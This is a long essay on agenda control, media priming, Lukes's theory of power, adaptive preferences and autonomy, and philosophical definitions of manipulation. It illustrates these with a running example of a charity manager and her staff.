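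In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested whether television coverage of a problem causes people to rank it as more important. They ran two experiments in New Haven, with 28 and 44 residents, who came in on several days running to watch what they took to be the previous evening's news. The researchers had edited the recordings, adding stories about a particular problem for some groups and leaving them out for others. In the first experiment, people who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences moved defence from sixth to second place among eight national problems. In the second, extra stories about pollution moved it from fifth to second. Inflation hardly moved, but participants had already ranked it near the top.

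The experiments also showed priming, in which a problem that has been on people's minds counts for more when they judge something else. Participants who had watched stories about a problem gave more weight to President Carter's handling of it when they rated his overall performance.

Priming can change an overall judgement a good deal even if none of its parts change. Take a viewer who gives Carter 7 out of 10 on pollution and 3 out of 10 on defence. If defence makes up a quarter of her overall rating, she gives him

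0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.

After a week of stories about defence, it might make up three quarters, and she gives him

0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.

She still thinks exactly what she thought about his record on each problem. (These numbers are invented.)

Because the researchers assigned the newscasts at random, these results are much better evidence of cause than the Chapel Hill correlation. But the groups were very small, and the participants had agreed to sit and watch, while people at home change the channel. The final questionnaire also came only a day after the last broadcast, and defence may drop down the list again after the next week's news.

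Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White ran a randomised experiment with 48 American news outlets, most of them small, for *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject, such as immigration or jobs, at the same time. The researchers picked pairs of weeks that they expected to be similar and chose at random which week in each pair the articles would appear. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the broader policy area between the two weeks.

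The articles produced about 13,166 additional posts over the week. The paper reports this as an increase of about 63 percent relative to one day's volume, which is roughly 9 percent more discussion than usual over the seven days. That's still a large effect for a handful of mostly small outlets. But the study measured what people posted, and someone may post about water policy without thinking it more important than before. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2 percentage points towards the articles' position, so some of their influence may have been ordinary persuasion.

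### When is an agenda legitimate?

Nobody in these cases needed to say anything false. The manager can announce every result correctly, and each result reflects what a majority prefers. An editor can run a week of accurate stories about defence. The effect comes from which items appear, in what order and how often, so checking each statement would not reveal it. This is a serious problem for any account that treats manipulation as a kind of lying.

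Selection can't be wrong in itself, though. If a committee has two hours and ten items that need twenty minutes each, somebody has to leave out four. A newspaper has one front page, and a chatbot that listed every consideration would be useless. We can reasonably ask that people know the rules for selection in advance and that anyone who loses out can challenge the result. At the charity, any two members might be able to add an item, and any item the committee postpones might automatically come first at the next meeting. The manager could still put the roof ahead of pay in March, but she couldn't keep postponing pay all year.

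Open rules don't remove every arbitrary result. If a committee with cyclic preferences voted on the order of its votes, each voter would back the order that led to their favourite option, and the same cycle would recur. The committee could instead draw lots or always take motions in the order they arrived. The outcome would still depend on the order, but nobody could choose the order to suit themselves.

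Relying on people to object when someone abuses an agenda would be risky. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that chairs in a laboratory experiment arranged votes in their own favour and that members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs were more likely than others to return support. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob steered groups' decisions by designing subcommittees and voting rules, and participants thought the arrangement fair. It may have been fair, but they might well have said the same of a rigged procedure.

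Pliny's manoeuvre holds up fairly well by these standards. He demanded the separate count in front of the whole Senate and gave his reasons, though he faced so many interruptions that he had to set out the full argument later in his letter. His opponents understood the manoeuvre and countered it. The members of the flying club could read every question on their ballot, but unless somebody told them that its designers had chosen the questions to get a particular fleet, they had no reason to ask for different ones.

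## Can power work by shaping what people want?

Controlling an agenda doesn't change what people want, so the losers can at least notice that they didn't get it. When the charity's manager talks about loyalty until the staff are ashamed of their pay claim, they no longer have an unmet want to notice. Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that shaping wants in this way is also power, and that the most effective use of power is to prevent a conflict from arising at all. In 2005 he reprinted the essay almost unchanged and added two long chapters, which conceded a good deal to his critics but defended this central claim.

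### Three complaints about the second dimension

Lukes complained that Bachrach and Baratz looked only for decisions, only for conflict and only for grievances.

A bias can last for years without anyone deciding on it. A company may follow a policy that no single member chose, and the way an organisation is set up can have effects of its own. If the charity has always advertised its jobs as a vocation, it will tend to attract people who don't like to ask about money, even if no manager planned it.

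Identifying power by looking for conflict doesn't fit Bachrach and Baratz's own list of ways to get compliance, which includes authority and manipulation, since these may involve no open conflict. It also misses what Lukes called the "supreme exercise of power", which is getting other people to have the desires you want them to have. He included the total thought control of *Brave New World*, but also the partial shaping of desires through control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing.

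Lukes asked what counts as a grievance. It might be a demand, a complaint about daily life that isn't aimed at anyone, or a vague unease. People may also have no grievance because they can't imagine living differently, or because they believe their position is natural or ordained by God. Assuming that consensus is genuine whenever nobody complains rules out manipulated consensus by definition.

That last argument shows that silence doesn't prove consent. But silence doesn't prove manipulation either, so Lukes still needs a way to tell when power has shaped people's wants.

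### A counterfactual and a mechanism

Where there is no open conflict to show what B would otherwise have done, Lukes requires a researcher to establish two things:

- a counterfactual: B would otherwise have thought, wanted or done something different
- a mechanism: the means by which A, by acting or failing to act, prevented this.

Neither a comparison with similar staff elsewhere nor a record of what a manager did is enough alone to show that she shaped what her staff want. Suppose the staff of one charity never ask for a rise, while staff on the same wages at a similar charity nearby ask every year. That suggests something is holding the first group back, but it might be the charity's accounts rather than the manager. A recording of the manager's speech about family would show what she did, but her staff may never have wanted to ask for a rise anyway.

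Several influences can also have the same effect at once. Suppose the manager and a popular trustee both give the speech, and either speech would have been enough. Dahl's measure of power compares what happens with and without one person's action, so it gives zero for each of them. Lukes says both exercised power in an "operative" sense, although neither made a difference to the result, and he calls power that does make a difference "effective". The same problem can arise with wants, which usually come from many places, including parents, schools, advertisers and friends. Each might add almost nothing to what the others had already done, even if together they formed the want.

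Lukes borrowed an idea from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci to find out what people would otherwise have wanted. Gramsci noticed that a group may profess one view of the world but occasionally act on another. Lukes therefore suggested watching what people do in "abnormal times", when the apparatus of power weakens. Gramsci's example was the Church, which suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution violently cut it off from its followers. Lukes added the example of how Czechs reacted when controls relaxed in 1968.

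In normal times, a researcher can watch how people respond to a chance to leave a low social position. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India frequently tried to rise by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rituals, although this was forbidden in theory. His finding casts doubt on the caste system as an example of people genuinely agreeing on different values, which is how outsiders often saw it. Lukes admitted that trying to rise within a hierarchy may mean accepting it. He thought it more telling that Dalits, whom he called Untouchables, had converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism in 1956.

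Lukes says that such evidence can never be conclusive. The conversions are good evidence that many Dalits rejected their position when they saw a way out. They are much weaker evidence that those Dalits had ever accepted it, and if those Dalits never had, nobody had shaped what they wanted.

### How would someone shape a want?

The blog post *Lukes on power* criticises Lukes for saying very little about the social mechanisms of power. This is a fair criticism of the 1974 essay, which mostly discusses why these mechanisms are hard to identify. They may involve inaction, groups rather than individuals, or people who don't realise what they are doing.

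Lukes gives the example of a drug company that sells a medicine without knowing it is dangerous. In his view, the company still exercises power over its customers, because it could have found out. Cigarette companies didn't exercise this power before anybody suspected that smoking was harmful. Lukes also requires that the people with power could have acted differently. If they couldn't, he attributes the result to the structure of society and not to anyone's power. Whether manipulation requires intention is a separate question.

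The 2005 chapters explain the mechanisms better. They quote John Stuart Mill's account of how Victorian women came to accept their subjection. A wife depended on her husband for every privilege or pleasure, and she could generally gain social standing only through him. Being attractive to men therefore became the main aim of a girl's education. Men took advantage of this by presenting meekness and submission as essential to being attractive. Each step helps explain the next, and a historian could check the steps against schoolbooks and marriage law.

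The philosopher Jon Elster doubted that rulers can deliberately produce resignation in their subjects, because he thought such states of mind were essentially by-products, which nobody can bring about by trying. That seems too strong. A parent can sing a child to sleep, even though people can't send themselves to sleep by trying hard. Elster was more convincing when he warned against assuming that whoever benefits from a state of mind caused it. If the staff's modesty saves the charity £30,000 a year, the manager has a motive to encourage it, but that doesn't show that she caused it. Lukes agrees that a claim of causation needs evidence.

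### Real interests and relative autonomy

Under Lukes's 1974 definition, A exercises power over B only by acting against B's interests, so changing what B wants isn't enough. Because A may have shaped what B now wants, Lukes defined B's real interests as what B would want if B were able to make the choice. B must be able to choose with "relative autonomy", and in particular independently of A's power. Lukes gave democratic participation as an example of such conditions.

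The charity staff's real interests are therefore what they would choose if they could meet without the manager and look at the accounts, with nobody's feelings or contract at stake, rather than whatever an outsider thinks they deserve. Even under those conditions, the staff might decide not to ask.

Lukes insisted that identifying B's real interests "is not up to A, but to B". Otherwise anyone who controlled other people could claim to be doing it for their own good. He considered a stricter rule, that controlling people who object is never in their real interests because they have a real interest in their own autonomy. This would be a strong defence against tyranny, but under it most or all influence would be power. He settled for the view that A may exercise power over B for a time in B's real interests, and that the power ends once B recognises those interests.

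The political theorist Ted Benton objected in 1981 that, because B isn't actually free of A, an observer still has to work out what B would want if they were, and decide which imaginary conditions count. Even if A withdraws, a third party might be influencing B. If the charity's staff meet without the manager, for example, a persuasive union organiser may be in the room.

Alan Bradshaw had taken this worry further in 1976. If we keep removing influences to find out what B really wants, we end up in what he called a "ridiculously barren, asocial arena". People who had grown up without parents, schools or neighbours would hardly have wants we could recognise as their own.

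In 2005 Lukes replied that no single list of real interests will settle every moral argument, and that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain. For example, Keith Dowding, a political scientist who analyses power in terms of people's choices, says that constraints on those choices can work against their wider interests. Lukes applied this to steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who had to choose between clean air and jobs. It would be in their best interests not to face that choice, but avoiding it would require nationwide pollution controls.

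Lukes also cited women's development groups in Andhra Pradesh, India. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum reported that members soon stopped seeing value in traditions of deference they had once thought good. Lukes finds this compelling if nobody else was putting pressure on the women. That condition is hard to meet, because the people who ran the groups presumably had their own views about deference and could have influenced the members.

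Bradshaw's objection rules out finding wants that are free of all influence, but Lukes needs only wants that are free of the particular power in question. We can consider whether the staff would have asked for a pay rise if the manager had never mentioned loyalty, without considering what they would want if they had had no upbringing. The answer can show that the manager changed what the staff wanted, but not that their earlier want was any more their own.

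### Quiet in an Appalachian valley

A reader of the blog post replied that John Gaventa had already supplied the sociology that Lukes's theory lacked. Gaventa, a political sociologist, studied the Clear Fork Valley, in the coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee, for *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). He wanted to explain why people facing severe inequality sometimes stay quiet and sometimes rebel.

Gaventa mainly compared one valley at different times, whereas Crenson had compared two cities. He began with the industry that turned it into a company valley, then covered the union protest that rose and collapsed between 1929 and 1933. He then turned to voting, local issues and "non-issues" in his own day, and to the reform movement inside the United Mine Workers of America.

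A history like this suits the method of observing people in abnormal times. If miners organise whenever the hold over them loosens and go quiet when it tightens again, contentment is a poor explanation of their quiet. Comparing one place at different times also avoids some of the problems of comparing Gary and East Chicago, which differed in more than one way. But other conditions change over time too. The protest of 1929 to 1933 coincided with the start of the Great Depression, which gave miners new reasons to protest, regardless of what they had wanted before.

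Even if changes in control explain the protests, it doesn't follow that anyone had shaped what the miners wanted. Lukes quotes the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of reasons why people submit to treatment that harms them. They may be resisting in secret, getting something in return, lacking the means to rebel, or failing to see where their interests lie. Tilly's last entry is "all of the above", which Lukes accepts. We should expect different things when control weakens, depending on which of these reasons apply.

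| Why people are quiet | What they would probably say in private | What they would probably do when control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| They are content | They have no complaint | Nothing much |
| They are afraid | They complain bitterly | Protest as soon as it seems safe |
| They get something in return | They grumble, but call it a fair bargain | Protest if the benefits stop |
| Others have shaped their wants | They think that asking would be wrong or hopeless | Little at first, and more as they hear other views |

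A sudden revolt is better evidence that people were afraid than that someone had shaped their wants. People who start demanding something the week after a company's guards leave probably wanted it the week before. To show that someone had shaped their wants, a researcher would need evidence that those wants changed gradually, ideally from what people told their families while they were publicly silent.

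Coercion is a serious rival explanation for people's silence in other places too. *Power, quiescence, and pollution* looks partly at coercive methods of keeping residents quiet in Blackwell, Oklahoma, a town that a zinc smelter had contaminated with lead, zinc and cadmium. Gaventa himself later argued, in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – revisited* (2019), that commentators preoccupied with Appalachia's support for Donald Trump had overlooked widespread resistance there, both past and present.

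### Hidden dissent

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott used studies of slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons to examine what subordinate people say in private. In front of their masters, they appeared to accept their place, like the wise peasant in the Ethiopian proverb Scott took as his motto, who bows deeply to the passing lord and silently farts. In the slave quarters or the tavern, they mocked their masters and imagined the whole order turned upside down.

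Scott distinguished two versions of the theory he opposed. In the thick version, people come to believe in the values that justify their subordination, while in the thin version they only come to think it inevitable. He thought the evidence was against both. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and nearly always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

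This is strong evidence that historians who rely on public behaviour will find far too much consent, but weaker evidence that real consent is rare. Lukes replied that Scott had shown one common response to domination but hadn't ruled out others. When the private evidence is missing, Scott recommends reading obedience as a tactic, and Lukes points out that this assumes what Scott needs to prove. The same person may also feign consent on some matters while sincerely consenting on others. Even Scott allowed that the evidence from Gaventa's valley supported both the thick and the thin version.

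Scott's cases are also nearly all brutal. He himself suggested that harsh coercion almost inoculates people against willing compliance, because someone who obeys to avoid a whipping needs no further reason to obey. Lukes doesn't find this obvious. But if it's true, we should expect power to shape wants mainly where the pressure is mild, and Scott mostly didn't study such cases. For example, the charity's staff can resign whenever they like, and nobody has threatened them. If they feel uneasy about asking for money, they can't easily explain it as fear of her, so they may more readily conclude that asking is wrong.

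### Who says that people are mistaken?

Polsby attacked the idea of real interests as early as 1963. He wrote that an analyst who can assign interests to a class can accuse it of "false class consciousness" whenever its members disagree with the analyst. Nothing workers said or did could then count against the theory.

Some Marxists did argue like this. Lukes cites György Lukács, who credited the working class with a consciousness that was neither the sum nor the average of what its members thought. Lukes's own version is less open to this objection, because B's choices can prove the observer wrong. If the staff could meet freely and see the full accounts, and still turned down a pay rise, anyone who had said they really wanted one would have to drop the claim.

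Colin Hay, another political scientist, complained in 1997 that the theory was condescending because it treated ordinary people as "ideological dupes" while academics in their ivory tower could see what was good for them. Lukes answered that by false consciousness he meant the effect of a power to mislead people through censorship, false information or encouraging bad reasoning. This power is only ever partly effective, and people can give in to pressures they understand very well. He quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo, who says that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly which standards they are meeting and what they would lose by not meeting them.

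This answer avoids the condescension, since anyone can be misled, including academics. But it also narrows the theory. If the manager hides an £80,000 reserve, we can say exactly what the staff got wrong. If she merely praises people who don't care about money, the staff may come to share her taste without believing anything false. She has shaped what they want, but it's hard to say what they are mistaken about.

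Lukes's 1974 definition also mixes description with condemnation. Two researchers might agree on what the manager said and how it changed the staff, but disagree about whether she exercised power because they disagree about whether a rise would be good for the staff. Lukes accepts this. He thinks that power is an unavoidably evaluative idea and that calling people powerful assigns them responsibility. It would be clearer to establish first what changed people's wants and then argue about whether it harmed them.

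People can also be misled without anyone misleading them. Suppose the staff grew up believing that decent people don't discuss money, and the manager benefits without having said a word. Brian Barry and Dowding would call this luck rather than power, because she neither intended it nor did anything to bring it about. Lukes thinks some such cases are among the most effective forms of power. His own conditions suggest that a manager who knows why nobody asks, and who could easily raise the subject herself, bears some responsibility for the silence, while one who couldn't have known is just lucky. Lukes also warns against the "paranoid fallacy" of assuming that whenever people lack power, somebody powerful must have arranged it.

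### What Lukes changed

By 2005 Lukes thought that he had been wrong to define power as affecting people against their interests. He made three main changes.

- Power is a capacity, which people may have without using it. A manager whose staff would never dare to ask for a rise has power over them even in a year when she says nothing.
- Power can benefit the people subject to it. Parents, teachers and sports coaches have power over others, and they often use it to make them more capable.
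- The essay's real subject was domination, and in particular how powerful people get others to comply willingly. This is only one kind of power.

He also admitted that he had written as if there were only two parties, A and B, each with a single set of interests. A staff member may want more money, a night shelter that stays open and the good opinion of her colleagues, and she can't choose between them by appealing to a single "real interest".

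Lukes defines domination as making people less free to live as their own "nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he took from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. This is a clear improvement, because we can now say that a good teacher has power over her pupils without first deciding whether she is harming them. But people disagree about what someone's nature and judgement require, and Lukes says no neutral definition will end that disagreement.

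The third edition (2021) kept domination at the centre. Lukes added chapters called "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension", and the new material includes empirical cases. In 2005 he had written that power is at its most effective when least observable, but in a short restatement shortly before the third edition, he said only that it "can be" most effective then. The later wording is easier to defend, since police and armies are often effective in plain view.

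### Is rational persuasion power?

Lukes couldn't decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, and in 1974 he answered "yes and no". He called the difficulty an antinomy, a clash between two principles that both seem true. In this case, we explain people's actions by their causes, but we also treat people as able to act on reasons.

His requirements for showing power don't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The staff who dropped their claim after reading honest accounts would have kept asking if they hadn't seen them, so the counterfactual holds. The mechanism is easy to identify, because the manager gave them the figures. Her talk of loyalty meets both requirements in the same way.

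In 1974, Lukes used interests to set persuasion apart, listing it among the forms of influence that involve no conflict of interests. But people with opposed interests often persuade each other. A manager who wants to keep wages down may show her staff accurate accounts, and the staff may rightly find them convincing. The 2005 definitions handle this case better. Under them, someone who argues well has a kind of power, and the question is whether she dominates the people she convinces or leaves them free to follow their own judgement.

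Using relative autonomy to answer this question is circular. Suppose we say that showing the staff the accounts was legitimate because they accepted them autonomously. For Lukes, people choose autonomously when they choose independently of the other person's power. So we would already have to know whether showing them the accounts was an exercise of power, which is the question we are trying to answer.

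## When is a want a person's own?

We might avoid the circle in Lukes's use of relative autonomy by examining the want instead of the power. Philosophers treat whether a want is a person's own as a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as governing oneself by desires and considerations that aren't "simply imposed externally". The definition needs the word "simply" because every want has some causes outside the person who has it.

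### The dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) came close to saying that a want is suspect if somebody else produced it. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, he attacked the idea that rich countries urgently need to produce more because people want more. He argued that production itself creates many of those wants, because people want what they see their neighbours have bought, and because companies advertise. He called this the dependence effect. A hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him that he wants food, so Galbraith reasoned that wants that depend on advertising can't be very urgent. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off when a country produces more, since they may just have more wants to satisfy.

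Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons simply turned up, there would be every reason to get him his shirts. The problem arises if he breeds the demons himself and each new shirt stirs them up further. Galbraith was making a subtler point than the comparison with advertising that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents, since he didn't object to every want with a strange origin. But he also wrote that a person's urgent wants must be "original with himself", which is a much stronger requirement.

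Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, argued that hardly any want would count as a person's own if it had to originate with that person. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn what to want from those around them. Hayek's taste for the novels of Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope didn't originate with him. Nobody wanted literature before there was any, and schools deliberately teach children to like it. If wants counted for little because producers had created them, literature, music and painting would be nearly worthless.

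This is a decisive objection to the stronger requirement. It also shows that a want can arise from the process that satisfies it and still be worth satisfying. It does not refute Galbraith's more cautious conclusion, because production could still create wants as fast as it satisfies them.

Hayek also denied that producers control what people want. Each producer tries to, but its influence competes with that of all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. That concession matters outside economics because some influences, like the manager's talk of loyalty, may have very little competition.

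### Two contented workers

If every want has outside causes, a want can only be suspect because of how those causes worked or because of what the person wants. To compare the criteria philosophers have proposed, suppose Ruth and Dean both work nights at the charity's shelter for £26,000 a year. Both say they are happy there and don't want another job.

Ruth spent four years as a letting agent on £34,000, disliked it, tried an office job at the council, and then chose the shelter. Dean has worked at the shelter since he left school. For nine years the manager has told him that nobody else would employ someone without qualifications, and he has stopped looking. The council's hostel across town regularly hires people like him and pays them £31,000.

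Most people would probably say that Ruth's contentment is more her own than Dean's is his. The criteria explain this judgment in different ways, and some don't fully support it.

### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster gave the name "adaptive preference" to a want that has adjusted to what a person can get. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks in the title chapter why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the available options have already shaped those wants. If satisfying wants is all that matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. Richard Holton adds in his preface to the 2016 edition that this view would give no guidance if people's wants adapted completely, because people would then be satisfied whatever anyone did.

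Elster thought some adaptation was compatible with autonomy. A Buddhist who sees that something is out of reach, for example, may deliberately train herself to stop wanting it, which Elster called character planning. In the fox's case, by contrast, a drive he doesn't notice changes what he wants and spares him the discomfort of wanting what he can't have.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that these cases differ, but argues that awareness alone can't be the difference, because people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and those wants seem autonomous. He proposes that a want lacks independence if its explanation can hold only while it is hidden from the person. Hunger passes this test because people still feel it after learning what causes it. A want for ice decream would fail if a cinema had produced it by flashing pictures of ice cream too briefly for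 the audience to notice. (Real subliminal advertising is probably far less effective.) People who learn about the pictures may find other reasons to want ice cream, or they may treat the want as a nuisance. Either way, the pictures alone no longer explain a want that they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

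Ruth passes this test easily, because she learned from experience what the other jobs were like, and Elster distinguished learning from adaptation. Whether Dean passes depends on how he became content. If he gradually stopped thinking about other jobs because doing so upset him, he is like the fox. But he may have told himself that since there was nothing else, he had better learn to like the shelter. That would be character planning, and he would pass even though his plan rested on a falsehood, because Elster's distinction covers how people respond to their limits but not how they came to believe in them.

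Colburn's version does better here. If Dean realised that he believed the manager only because she had repeated herself for nine years, he would presumably stop believing her, so that part of the explanation has to stay hidden too.

### Would the person reject the want?

Another approach, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, holds that a want is someone's own if they wholeheartedly identify with it. But a hypnotist could implant both the want and the person's approval of it. Natalie Stoljar describes this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* and explains that some philosophers responded by also considering how the person came to have the want.

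John Christman's account is the best-known example. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the 1991 version, which has three conditions:

- The person didn't resist the development of the want while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it.
- This lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The self-reflection is at least minimally rational.

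By 2009 Christman was asking whether people who reflected on how a want arose would feel alienated from it, that is, would judge it badly or recoil from it. The change helps with someone who loves playing the piano but hated the teacher who bullied her into practising. She would have resisted the bullying, but she doesn't reject her want to play. People who still accept a want after learning how it arose give it their reflective endorsement.

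Ruth knows how she came to prefer the shelter and has no complaint about it. Dean would first have to learn about the hostel and how wrong the manager was. He might then be furious and apply for a job at the hostel, in which case his contentment wasn't his own. Or he might resent the nine years of discouragement and still prefer the shelter, where he knows the regulars and can walk to work. On the 2009 version, his want would then be his own despite its history. This seems right, because the manager's claim would no longer be keeping him at the shelter.

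Christman's test puts no limit on what people may autonomously want. Someone can choose to enter a convent or a very traditional marriage and still pass the test. This appeals to many feminist philosophers, who don't want a theory of autonomy to prescribe how women should live.

### Wants that harm the person

Other philosophers doubt that any history could make certain wants autonomous. Thomas Hill described a wife who wears what her husband likes, moves to further his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his, and who doesn't seem to mind. On what Stoljar calls "strong substantive" accounts, a preference for subservience can't be autonomous, even if the wife calmly endorses it.

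Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, discussed poor working women in India who stayed with violent husbands. One of them, Vasanti, thought the abuse was "painful and bad" but part of what a woman who depended on a man had to put up with. Nussbaum attributed such attitudes to lifelong habituation. She argued that we can't judge from Vasanti's acceptance alone whether she is living well, because a good life also requires real opportunities, including the opportunity to live without violence.

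Serene Khader's 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, reviewed by Ann Cudd in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines adaptive preferences by their relation to basic flourishing. They are inconsistent with it, and people form them in conditions that don't favour it but might give them up after examining them and experiencing better conditions. Khader doesn't require the adaptation to be unconscious or irrational, so a woman may have reasoned well about her options and still need better ones. Khader also denies that the adaptation shows a lack of autonomy.

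Ruth and Dean want the same thing, so a test that considered only the content of their wants would treat them alike. If £26,000 pays for rent, food and some life outside work, neither want conflicts with basic flourishing, so neither is adaptive in Khader's sense, even though the manager misled Dean for nine years. If the pay left both of them skipping meals, both wants would be worrying. But Ruth has already lived on more money and given it up, so better conditions seem unlikely to change her mind, while nobody knows whether they would change Dean's. Khader's definition can therefore separate the two, but only because it also considers people's circumstances and what might persuade them.

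Whether a want harms someone and whether it is their own seem to be separate questions. Ruth might knowingly choose a job that is bad for her, and Dean might be doing fine in a job he wouldn't have chosen. If we treated the two questions as one, "autonomous" would apply only to lives that are acceptable from a particular political or theoretical point of view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

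### Indoctrination that produces its own endorsement

Christman's test relies on how people react to their own history, but indoctrination can shape that reaction too. Paul Benson made this objection in 1991, using the example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has plenty of friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. If someone explained how the fashion industry had taught her to care so much, she might well answer that looks do matter. Benson thought such norms were too deeply ingrained for her to have resisted them, even if she had watched herself acquire them.

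Whether a person approves of a want doesn't settle whether it is her own, because the approval or disapproval may itself be learned. Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife who has learned to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to have no disobedient wants. Her reluctance to wash up seems more her own than her disapproval of that reluctance.

Christman can reply that endorsement doesn't count if something inhibited the person's reflection. This rules out the approval of a cult member whom the leaders keep exhausted and isolated, but it is less clear that it rules out the student's approval. If the condition excluded only influences that prevent reflection altogether, it would exclude very few. In *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Christman (2025) himself doubts that the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine would be completely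 unable to reflect.

A better reply is to treat the quality of reflection as a matter of degree and try to improve it. Diana Meyers described education programmes about female genital cutting that did this. One encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another invited them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but came from different cultures. The women could still decide either way, but they had more to compare. Dean's endorsement would mean little in the manager's office, but much more after a week of shifts at the hostel and a few conversations with people who had moved there. A want would probably still pass Christman's test if the person's upbringing were so thorough that no such experience could shake it.

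### The reflecting self was also shaped

Dean has to reflect with a mind that the manager has helped to shape for nine years. If he has to check his wants against his considered opinions, it seems he must also check those opinions, and then whatever he checks them against. This regress would make autonomy impossible if autonomy required a self that nobody had influenced. But, as with Lukes's real interests, it is enough to be free of the particular influence in question. Dean can check what the manager told him against things she had no part in, such as the hostel's advertisement, his sister's experience of changing jobs, and his sense of which parts of the work he enjoys.

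This reply fails if one source has shaped almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from "global" manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. The victim then has nothing independent to check a want against. Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, whose sadistic father raised him to share his values, is close to this. Wolf concluded that JoJo wasn't free, but her test was whether he could still tell right from wrong, which requires a moral standard from outside his own mind.

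Even people who haven't suffered anything so drastic may know little about why they want what they want. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman recognised that requiring reflection seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Colburn requires less. He imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without comparing the two careers. Her choice can still be autonomous if she knew the alternatives and could have explained her decision when asked.

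### The risk of paternalism

Anyone who decides that another person's want isn't really theirs may feel entitled to ignore it. Observers also misjudge such wants, and Khader describes three common mistakes. They may think someone prefers a situation when she is only making the best of it. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex could mean losing her husband's income and her physical safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

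Uma Narayan's study of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women veil and live in relative seclusion, shows how much an observer can miss. The women say openly that seclusion limits their education and makes them dependent on men. But they also value the standing it gives them, and they rely on income from a shrine that attracts visitors partly because the women appear pure. If campaigners assumed the women were brainwashed and got the shrine closed, the women would be poorer.

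Khader (*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, 2020) argues that if people could be autonomous only under just social conditions, all oppressed people would become legitimate targets for paternalism. People who resist a reform may be right about how it would affect them, and reformers who override them lose that information. Khader therefore wants institutions to work out with the people concerned what would improve their lives.

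Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how we should treat people. It may be wrong to treat Vasanti as lacking autonomy even if she does lack it. This is a good objection to Khader's theory of autonomy but not to her practical advice, because doubting that a want is someone's own doesn't justify overriding it. Someone with doubts about Dean can show him the hostel's advertisement, help him arrange a visit and then accept his decision. Ruth loses nothing if she sees the advertisement too. Khader admits that some people will still not want what is good for them after deliberation, and that these are the difficult cases for her view.

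## What makes an influence manipulative?

Whether the manager manipulated Dean depends on what she did, and perhaps on what she was trying to do. She may have manipulated him even if his contentment at the shelter turned out to be his own.

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation by looking for cases it gets wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that the intuitions behind such tests may be peculiar to philosophers from Western, educated and rich societies, so one exotic counterexample isn't enough to reject a definition. The most troublesome cases, however, are ordinary ones, such as nagging and guilt trips.

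### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware argued in 1981 that manipulation works without its target knowing or understanding how. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists Ware's four conditions for saying that A manipulated B:

- A changes B's tastes, values or choices, or B's reasons for those choices.
- A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for example by withholding information, to make B more likely to choose as A wishes.
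- B doesn't know about A's influence or doesn't understand it.
- People would normally hold someone in A's position responsible for the results.

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more briefly as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this definition especially influential.

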